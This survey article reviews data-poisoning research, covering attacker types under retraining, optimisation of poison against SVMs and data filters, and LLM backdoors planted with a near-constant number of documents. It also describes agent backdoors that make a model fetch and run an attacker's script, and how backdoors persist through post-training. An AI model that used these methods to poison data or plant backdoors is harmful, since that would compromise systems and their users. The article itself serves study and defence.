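# One-shot and adaptive data poisoning: how retraining changes what an attacker can do

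## Training schedules and the kinds of poisoning attacker

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The system adjusts itself to fit examples, so anyone who can plant or alter some of them (the poison) can influence its later behaviour. Attackers usually work under a budget, which limits how many examples they may add or alter, or how far they may change each one. Some attackers want the model to perform badly in general, and some want it to make one particular mistake. Others want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

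Spam filters can be poisoned because they learn from mail that strangers send. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that gives each word a spam score based on the spam and legitimate mail it has seen. The simplest attack is to send messages containing an entire English dictionary, about 98,000 words. These messages really are spam, so the victim trains the filter on them as spam, which raises the scores of ordinary words and makes legitimate mail look suspicious. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users.

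That 1% counts messages, and dictionary messages are very long. 204 of them contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail combined, so whether a budget is small depends on whether it counts messages or words.

A narrower version of the attack needs far fewer words. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client can send the client spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 300 attack messages against a 5,000-message inbox. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

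In these scenarios, an organisation retrains its filter periodically, say every week, but the experiments measured the damage after a single round of training. What happens the following week depends on what the organisation keeps or discards and whether the spammer is still sending emails.

### Three training schedules

The simplest schedule is to train once. A developer gathers a dataset, trains a model on it and deploys it. The attacker has only one chance to poison the data, before training starts. If the attack succeeds, the model stays poisoned for as long as people use it, because the defender never retrains it.

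Many systems instead retrain from scratch at intervals, each time collecting data, fitting a new model and deploying it. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, simulated this with 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months. They trained each month's model on all earlier months to predict a headline's category. If the trainer keeps all past data, poison never leaves the dataset, but its share falls as clean data accumulate. The spammer's 101 messages in 10,000 fall from about 1% of the data to about 0.5% once clean messages have doubled the size of the archive.

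Instead of training on the full archive, a defender can train the model only on a recent window of data. If the model is retrained monthly with a three-month window, a poisoned example is used to train three models and then drops out. This helps against an attacker who poisons the data once, but much less against one who continues, who only has to replace the poisoned examples as fast as they expire. A window also holds less data than the full archive, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of it.

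Incremental updating is the third schedule. Here the trainer keeps the existing model and nudges it with new data, without going back to the old data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, give malware detectors as an example. The standard textbook method is online gradient descent, which takes one example at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

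Here $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters at step $t$, the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on the example $x_t$ with label $y_t$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The learner uses a poisoned example for one update and then discards it, but the change to $\theta$ remains, and every later update builds on it. The effect fades only if later examples move the parameters back.

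Continual learning applies the same idea to whole datasets or tasks. In the version that Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse, the new model $w_t$ is whichever $w'$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z \in D_t} \ell(w', z) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert w' - w_{t-1} \rVert^2_{H_t}$$

The first term is the average loss on the $n_t$ examples of the current dataset $D_t$. The second penalizes moving away from the previous model, with the matrix $H_t$ setting the strength of the penalty in each direction. A strong penalty limits the effect of poison but also limits legitimate learning. Weakening it lets the model adapt more but risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. The earlier datasets are no longer available in this setting, so a trainer who discovers poison in one of them cannot remove it and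 retrain from the start.

### Acting repeatedly and watching in between

The study of attacks on learners that retrain goes back to a group at Berkeley. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the learner. The second runs from targeted attacks on a few inputs to indiscriminate ones. The third separates integrity attacks, which let something harmful through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Data poisoning is causative, and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an indiscriminate availability attack.

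Barreno and colleagues also noticed that when a learner keeps training, its predictions change by design, so an attacker can try to steer the change, and a gradual attack may be hard to detect. Their three axes don't cover this. To describe attackers on a retrained system, we also need to know how often the attacker acts and whether they observe anything between actions.

A one-shot attacker fixes all the poison before training begins. An online attacker inserts poison at several points during training or retraining. An online attacker is also adaptive if each new poison depends on what the attacker has seen of the learner so far.

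An attacker who acts many times does not necessarily adapt, as a calculation by Barreno and colleagues shows. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats everything inside the sphere as normal. At each retraining, it adds only points that it already classes as normal. The attacker wants to move the sphere until it covers a forbidden target, and the best place for each poisoned point is on the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the target.

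All that remains to decide is how many poisons to insert in each round. In the simplest version of the model the attacker supplies all the data. The centre then moves, in each round, by a fraction of the radius equal to the new points' share of all points so far. If $M_i$ is the running total after round $i$, the movement after $T$ rounds, measured in radii, is

$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

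Suppose the attacker can add sixteen points. Adding them all in the first round moves the centre by one radius. Spreading them over five rounds so that the running total doubles each time (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) moves it by three radii, and adding one point per round for sixteen rounds moves it by about 3.4. Retraining helps the attacker here, and spreading the points over more rounds increases the effect.

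Yet the number of points and the number of rounds determine the whole schedule, so the attacker could write it out on the first day without observing the detector again. Barreno and colleagues assume the attacker knows the detector's current state, but in this version of the model the attacker can work out that state in advance because nobody else contributes data. Observing the detector becomes useful when data arrives that the attacker could not have predicted, such as other people's mail.

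The attacks that Wang and Feizi study are also spread out in time, but the attacker doesn't have to adapt. The attacker can insert or remove any number of examples and is limited only in when they can do so. "Earliness" is the time from the oldest poison to the end of data collection, and "duration" is the time from the oldest poison to the newest. If collection ends in December and an attack ran through September and October, its earliness is four months and its duration is two. The attacker cannot backdate anything. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers into static and dynamic, and does not count this kind as dynamic because success still depends on a single finished dataset.

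### What papers mean by "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because different groups of researchers use it for quite different advantages.

In theoretical work on statistics, "adaptive" usually means that the adversary can see the data before corrupting it. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether an adversary who can see the sample is effectively any stronger than one who cannot. Blanc and Valiant (2024) took up the same question in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Suppose a learner asks for 1,000 examples and the adversary may corrupt 1%. Under Blanc and Valiant's definitions, an adaptive adversary reads the sample and then replaces any ten examples. An oblivious adversary must act before the sample is drawn, by shifting the distribution it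 comes from by at most 1% in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event). Both are one-shot attackers, because neither acts twice or watches a model learn. Blanc and Valiant's longer term "sample-adaptive" avoids the ambiguity of "adaptive".

In work on online learning, an "adaptive" attacker is one who watches the learner. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) describes an attacker who may see how earlier poison affected the model and choose the next poison accordingly. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) uses the same idea in federated learning, where many participants train on their own private data and a central server merges their updates into one shared model. The attacker controls some of the participants, sees the shared model the server sends out, and adjusts from round to round. The unqualified phrase "adaptive attacker" is best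 kept for attackers who respond to the model in this way.

Security researchers mostly use "adaptive" to mean that the attacker knows the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which studies inputs altered to fool a trained model, defined an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), likewise ties adaptive attacks to knowledge of the mitigations in place. Poisoning research also uses the word this way. *SAGE* (2026) cleans training data by comparing it with examples already verified as poisoned or clean, and its "adaptive attacker" makes each poison look less like the verified poisons or more like the verified clean data. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) proposed calling attacks built with full knowledge of a defence "adapted", which would have removed the ambiguity,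 but the older usage persists.

An attacker can have one of these advantages without the other. The attacker in *Stealth by Conformity* watches the shared model across rounds but has no access to the server's rule for merging updates, which is the defence. Conversely, a spammer could study a filter's published defences, send one carefully designed batch and never check the result. So a defence reported to have survived "adaptive attacks" may not have been tested against an attacker who tries again after seeing how the last attempt went.

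### When success counts

Two attackers with the same knowledge and budget can behave differently if they want to cause damage at different times. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two such settings. In both, a simple classifier learns by online gradient descent from a stream of $T$ examples, and the attacker may change at most $K$ of them. In the semi-online setting, only the last model matters, so the attacker maximises $f(w_T)$, where $f$ measures the harm done by a model with parameters $w$. This fits a developer who trains on a stream and then deploys the finished model. In the fully-online setting, every intermediate model matters, so the attacker maximises the sum $\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$. The paper's example is a tool that predicts stock prices while it is still learning.

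Wang and Chaudhuri tested attacks on streams of 400 examples, and the positions the attacks targeted depended on the setting and the learning rate. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the most flexible semi-online attacks concentrated near the end of the stream, presumably because little clean data came afterwards to undo the harm. The fully-online attacks shifted towards the beginning, where each change can damage many later models, though they were more spread out on some image datasets. When the learning rate fell quickly, late examples barely changed the model, and the attacks concentrated at the beginning in both settings. An attacker who placed poison at random positions did worse than the best attack that used the order of the stream. Overall, the semi-online setting seemed easier to attack. The models were small linear classifiers, so the pattern may not carry over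 to large neural networks.

In both settings, Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including the order of the examples. Zhang and colleagues call this a clairvoyant attacker. It is an online attacker because it acts in sequence, but it doesn't need to watch the model train, since it can compute every future model beforehand from the data and the update rule. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but the clairvoyant attacker is a useful benchmark because an attacker with the same limits and goal who lacks the future data can at best match it. Zhang and colleagues use it to judge attackers who must plan around data they have not seen.

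The label "fully-online" then changed its meaning. In the 2019 work by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, a fully-online attacker knows the stream only up to the present and can add poison only at positions fixed beforehand. Their semi-online attacker still knows everything and can add poison anywhere. They call it "semi-online" because the learner is online while the attacker's knowledge and goal resemble those in older work on fixed datasets. A "fully-online attack" from 2018 is therefore much stronger than one from 2019, so comparing their results requires checking the definition.

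Wang and colleagues also proved that an attacker who can quickly corrupt a final model may still do little harm along the way. They constructed two artificial problems in which the attacker adds one poison for every ten clean examples. The learner's only defence is a cap on the size of its inputs, which a semi-online attacker can always overcome quickly. In one problem, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Each clean example contains all the information needed to learn this rule, and the attacker cannot cause mistakes on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the other problem, the data have 10,000 dimensions and the learner gets information about only one of them from each clean example. With probability above 99%, the attacker can cause mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples. Constant updating therefore favours the defender when the learner improves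 from clean data faster than the poison misleads it, but otherwise it can heavily favour the attacker.

The table below sets the main attackers side by side.

| Attacker | What they know | When they act | When success counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, oblivious (Blanc and Valiant) | The data distribution, without the sample | Once, before the sample exists | After training |
| One-shot, sample-adaptive (Blanc and Valiant) | The whole sample | Once, before training | After training |
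| Online, schedule fixed in advance (Barreno and colleagues) | The learning rule and the detector's state | In each retraining round | After the last round |
| Online, limited in time (Wang and Feizi) | No stated limit | Within a bounded period | On a model trained after collection ends |
| Clairvoyant, semi-online (Wang and Chaudhuri) | The whole stream, the learner and its defences | At up to *K* positions of their choice | On the final model |
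| Clairvoyant, fully-online (Wang and Chaudhuri) | The whole stream, the learner and its defences | At up to *K* positions of their choice | On every model, added up |
| Adaptive, fully-online in the 2019 sense (Wang and colleagues) | The stream so far, the learner and its defences | At positions fixed beforehand | On clean examples throughout the stream |
| Adaptive (Zhang and colleagues) | The update rule, plus the data and models so far | At every step | At every step, with later steps counting less |
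| Adaptive, in continual learning (Hu and Duan) | The current model and dataset, plus the history | On some or all tasks | On all tasks so far |

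## How a one-shot attacker chooses poison in advance

A one-shot attacker has to predict what a model will learn from a dataset that includes the poison. Choosing the poison is therefore an optimisation problem with two levels, because the attacker's result depends on the victim's training, which is itself an optimisation:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \quad \text{and} \quad |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c|$$

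$D_c$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $\epsilon$ sets the budget, so $\epsilon = 0.03$ means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. On the inner level, the victim finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss $L$ on the combined data. On the outer level, the attacker looks for the poison that makes the resulting model do as badly as possible on the test examples $D_{\text{test}}$. An attacker who wants to cause one particular mistake or plant a backdoor can use a different measure in the outer level.

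The attacker can't tell how good a set of poison is without training a model on it. Nobody can try every possible set, so attackers usually start with one and improve it in small steps.

### One step of the search

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out such a search for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. An SVM scores an input $x$ with

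$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b$$

where $y_j$ is the label (1 or −1) of training example $j$, $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $b$ is an offset. The weight $\alpha_j$ is zero for examples that lie safely on their own side of the margin, so only those on its edge or beyond it affect the result.

The attacker adds one example, $x_c$, with a fixed wrong label. To judge its effect, they collect a validation set of their own and try to maximise the SVM's loss on it:

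$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f(x_k)\bigr)$$

Suppose the SVM tells handwritten 7s from 1s. The attacker takes an image of a 7, labels it "1", adds it to the training data and trains an SVM. Next, they calculate how the SVM would respond if they changed the image slightly in some direction $u$. The change alters the image's similarity to other examples, and the weights and offset must then shift so that the examples on the edge of the margin stay exactly there. The shifts have to satisfy two linear equations:

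$$y_s\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial u} + Q_{ss}\,\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} = -\,\alpha_c\,\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_s^\top\,\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} = 0$$

where $s$ stands for the examples on the edge, $c$ for the poison, and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. The first equation keeps the edge examples in place, and the second keeps the weights of the two classes in balance. Once the attacker has solved them, they can work out what happens to each validation example $k$:

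$$\frac{\partial\, y_k f(x_k)}{\partial u} = Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial u} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u}$$

The first two terms come from the boundary moving as the SVM retrains, and the last comes from the poison's changed similarity to example $k$. The attacker adds these up over all the validation examples that contribute to the loss, then reverses the sign to get the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker moves the image a small distance in that direction, retrains, and repeats until the loss stops rising. Every term contains $\alpha_c$, so if the image reaches a point where the SVM gives it zero weight, the gradient vanishes and the search stalls.

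In the example runs that Biggio and colleagues report, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same mislabelled image did much less damage before the search improved it. The finished poison looked like a blend of the two classes. For example, the bottom of the 7 had straightened to resemble a 1. The training sets had only 100 digits, though, and results varied a lot between runs.

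This procedure is still a one-shot attack, even though it retrains the model after every step, because all of the retraining happens on the attacker's own computer and the victim receives only the final image. How well the poison works therefore depends on how closely the attacker's simulation matches the victim's training.

### What the attacker has to guess

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They concede that knowing the data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could use a substitute dataset from the same source. Someone attacking a neural network also has to guess its architecture, its training settings and the random seed, which determines details such as the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

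Training settings alone can decide whether an attack works. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports an experiment on 36 pairs of language models trained on the same poisoned data, where the two models in each pair differed only in their learning rate. All 16 successful attacks were on models with the higher rate. The experiment covered just one model family, but an attacker who had planned for the higher rate and met the lower one would have failed. The random seed matters most when the attacker has barely enough poison. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and reports that the seed determined whether the backdoor took hold when the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum.

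Some of the poison may never reach the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines what happens to text injected into web pages during crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. The text can be lost at any of these stages. The attacker also doesn't know when the crawl will happen.

A one-shot attacker can't correct a wrong guess, because the data is fixed before there is a model to examine. Trying again would mean waiting for the victim to train on new data, which would make the attacker an online attacker. A one-shot attacker can only hedge, either by choosing poison that works reasonably well under many different guesses or by using more poison than seems necessary.

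### The worst that any plan could do

The search by Biggio and colleagues can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so a defender may survive it only because the search was poor. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) offered an early way around this problem in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. They estimated an upper limit on the damage from any attack within a given budget and constructed an attack that often comes close to that limit.

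They consider a defender who discards outliers and trains on whatever remains in a "feasible set" $F$. Their first move is to replace the test loss with the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. The attacker is then trying to maximise exactly the quantity that the learner is trying to minimise. Their second move is to let the attacker choose the poison after seeing the model, which can only help the attacker and so gives an upper limit. Against a model that is already fixed, the best attack is simply to repeat the single worst point in $F$. For any parameters $\theta$, the worst-case loss is therefore at most

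$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. To find a low value of $U$, the algorithm finds the feasible point that the current model handles worst, adds it to the attack, updates the model on the clean data plus that point, and repeats this until it has used up the budget. The lowest $U$ along the way is the upper limit, and the collected points are the attack. As the number of points grows, the gap between the two closes.

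The limit holds only if training loss is a good guide to test loss and if the filter doesn't remove much useful clean data. It also requires a convex loss function (one with no misleading local minima), so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

How much an attacker could achieve depended heavily on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an idealised filter built from the true centre of each class. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the error never rose above 4% in any attack they tried, even with 30% poison. On IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker many ways to make poison that passes the filter.

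A real defender must estimate the class centres from data that already contains poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift those estimates enough to get much more extreme points past the defence, and the error on the digits rose to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the digits and the dog and fish images remained safe. A one-shot attacker with a small budget is therefore at a disadvantage when the classes are well separated, but in a much better position on text with many irrelevant words.

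### Planning around a filter

An attacker can plan for a defender's data filter even though the filter runs after the attacker has finished. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the attacker chooses poison to maximise the victim's test loss while keeping every poisoned point inside the region that the filter accepts.

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two measured distance from the class centres, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the centres. The other three flagged points with high training loss, points that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data, and points far from their nearest neighbours. The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would use, so an attack had to work against all five.

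Poisoned points that sit close together easily beat the nearest-neighbour filter, because they are one another's neighbours. Clustering also helped against the filters based on training loss and on patterns of variation, and it restricts the attacker little. Koh and colleagues proved that, for SVMs and logistic regression, any model an attacker can produce with many different poisoned points from a fixed, convex feasible set can also be produced with copies of just two, one per class. The two distance filters are harder to fool with a cluster, so the attacker adds them as explicit limits on where the poison can go.

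Two of their three attacks also avoid most of the cost of the two-level problem by working backwards. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters, which describe a model that does badly on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The faster of these attacks then looks for poison that makes the decoy the natural result of training. For a smooth convex loss, this means that the gradients of the loss at the decoy cancel out:

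$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; x, y) = 0$$

The attacker can solve this problem without retraining the model at every step. On the Enron spam dataset, this method reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while an improved version of the gradient search took 286 minutes.

With 3% poison, the best attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed. These results somewhat overstate what a less informed attacker could do, since this attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

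Koh and colleagues then tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the training procedure. They planned attacks for one strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) and had the defender train with a tenth of that strength. Against the first distance filter, the error caused by the gradient attack fell below 10%, while the most robust attack still caused 22%. Changing the defender's loss function or optimisation method made little difference against four of the filters. But all three attacks became much weaker against the filter based on training loss, because the poison no longer had the low loss the attacker had planned for. Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers should leave a safety margin against this filter.

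### Language models and the near-constant number

Searching like this is impractical for a large language model, because each step would require another enormous training run. Attackers who want a backdoor can use a simpler method: they write examples in which the trigger comes just before the behaviour they want, and count on the model to learn the connection. They mainly have to decide how many examples to plant.

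Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. This suggested that large models were safer, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each consisting of the start of an ordinary document, a trigger, and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

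The attack worked on every model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in two further settings. In the first, they continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switches it from English to German. In the second, they used fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that the hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about a sixth.

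This helps a one-shot attacker, who no longer needs to know how much other data the victim will collect. An attacker who thinks 250 documents will be enough can plant 500 to be safe, and collecting more clean data gives the victim little protection. Random shuffling, which most developers do, also helps the attacker by spreading the poison through the data. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, attacks worked best when the poison was spread evenly.

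Although the number doesn't change with the amount of data, it can change with other training settings. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90. The behaviours tested were also very simple, and the main experiments don't show whether such backdoors would survive the further training that developers normally do before release.

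### When the count isn't enough

*SilentCall*, a 2026 follow-up, partly supports the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden, so on a small dataset an attacker can't guard against failure just by adding more poison.

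In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, the share of poisoned examples mattered. The attack trained a model to bring up a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model answer Michael in German. One model never learned it from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, because the attack needs some clean data. Too much clean data could also weaken it. With 500 poisoned examples, the success rate fell once there was less than one, on average, in each batch, the group of examples used for one update. With 1,500, the attack kept working even among 400,000 clean examples. Batches of 64 or fewer reduced the success rate to zero, and an outside attacker normally can't find out the batch size.

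An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, without a trigger, still has to think in terms of share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the share of poison $\epsilon$ grew. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, roughly followed a power law:

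$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

If $C$ and $a$ stay fixed, doubling the clean data without adding poison roughly halves $\epsilon$ and reduces the damage by a factor of about $2^a$. In practice, both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training time. Still, large datasets seem to protect against this kind of attack in a way they don't against simple backdoors.

Which examples the attacker poisons matters a great deal, even when the number is right. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only which training examples were poisoned, keeping the model, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples the same. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. An attacker who can compare candidate sets in advance therefore has a large advantage over one who picks at random, and a defender who tests only random sets may badly underestimate the risk.

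The poison's wording also matters, especially when the attacker doesn't know what format the finished model will use. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. One version of the poison imitated conversations with an agent, using 32 public chat formats but not the victim's. The other used ordinary documents, such as forum answers and changelogs, that stated that the trigger goes with the command.

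Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. They tested 0.1% poison with file paths containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the plain statements succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. An attacker who states the rule in ordinary prose doesn't seem to need to guess the format.

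The budget was far larger than 250 documents, though. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded 20% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, but only 1.4% of the time with 2,500 documents. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that harder behaviours need much more poison.

The attacker can also change what this backdoor does after training. The backdoor always fetches its script from the same web address, so the attacker can replace the script at any time without altering the model again.

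## What later training does to poison planted once

A one-shot attacker cannot change the poison once training starts, but the victim will often train again. The victim may retrain from scratch with a new random seed or architecture, or keep training the same model on clean data. They may also learn about the attack and choose their next training method to defeat it.

### Retraining from scratch

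If the poison is still in the dataset, retraining from scratch gives it another chance to work. But the new model may differ from the one the attacker planned for, and some attacks depend heavily on that model's details. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced four published attacks on image classifiers and then changed the training conditions one at a time.

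One of these attacks, feature collision, shows why the model matters so much. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular photo of an airplane, $x_t$, for a frog. They take an ordinary photo of a frog, $x_b$, and look for a poisoned version of it:

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the part of a neural network that turns an image into a list of features. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the airplane, and the second keeps the image looking like the original frog. The victim then trains on the poison, which is correctly labelled "frog" but has almost the same features as the airplane, and the classifier learns to classify both as frogs.

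However, $f$ comes from the attacker's own copy of the network, and the two images may not be close in the features a different network computes. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in its original set-up, but in 4% when the victim used an architecture the attacker hadn't planned for. The success rates of two of the other attacks fell from 88% to 16% and from 69% to 2%.

The fourth attack, a backdoor triggered by a small patch in the image, kept its 86% success rate because its original test already used different architectures for the attacker and the victim. But the rate dropped to 1% when Schwarzschild and colleagues normalised the training images and randomly cropped and flipped them, which is standard practice.

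In a tougher test, the victim trained a new network from random starting parameters. The attacker could make only slight changes to 500 of the 50,000 training images. Five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. The exception was Witches' Brew, which was designed for training from scratch. It succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim used the attacker's architecture with a new seed, but in only 25% and 8% with two other architectures. On a second image dataset, where the victim used the attacker's architecture, another attack reached 44%, so a new seed alone isn't a dependable defence.

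An attacker who doesn't know which network the victim will use can also design the poison on several architectures at once. In tests where the victim fine-tuned an existing network and a tenth of the images were poisoned, this raised feature collision's success rate against unknown networks from 17% to 69%.

Simple backdoors in language models don't have this weakness, since the poison just pairs a trigger with a behaviour and isn't tuned to any network's features. Souly and colleagues' 250-document backdoor worked with all three seeds they tried. The seed may matter more for harder behaviours. The 20% success rate for the rare-string trigger that Hu and colleagues tested on agents came from a single run, and the average over three seeds was 10.5%.

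### Further training on clean data

After pretraining a language model, developers normally post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant before release. If only the pretraining data was poisoned, post-training does not repeat the poison, and the backdoor may fade.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, call this fading "backdoor absorption". They study a model owner who hands out training steps to outsiders, some of whom are malicious, but their measure of persistence is useful here too. They count how many clean training steps it takes for the attack's success rate to fall below a chosen threshold.

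Which of two backdoors lasts longer under later training can depend on the success rate the attacker needs. Souly and colleagues waited until their English-to-German backdoor worked nearly every time, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. With one mix, the success rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps.

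That experiment continued training on ordinary pretraining text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then applied two common post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

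They tried to plant four behaviours, each in a separate set of models:

| Behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Survived, and leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models in all but the smallest model |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
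| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish backdoor still survived when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

The last attack may have failed because safety training deals directly with harmful requests, whereas nothing in post-training teaches a model how to respond to a strange trigger at the end of a harmless question. But its failure does not necessarily show that safety training removes dangerous backdoors. The trigger still often made the models' answers incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour. They also point to earlier work on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training.

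Post-training can even make a dormant backdoor work. Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. Before post-training, the attack rarely worked because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives its instructions. The backdoor began to work once supervised fine-tuning taught them that format. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with file paths containing "anthropic" as the trigger, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

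Persistence also increased with model size. After all three stages, the same attack worked on 13.1% of prompts in the 600-million-parameter model and 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain rare associations better. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for prompt stealing, so the pattern may not hold for every behaviour.

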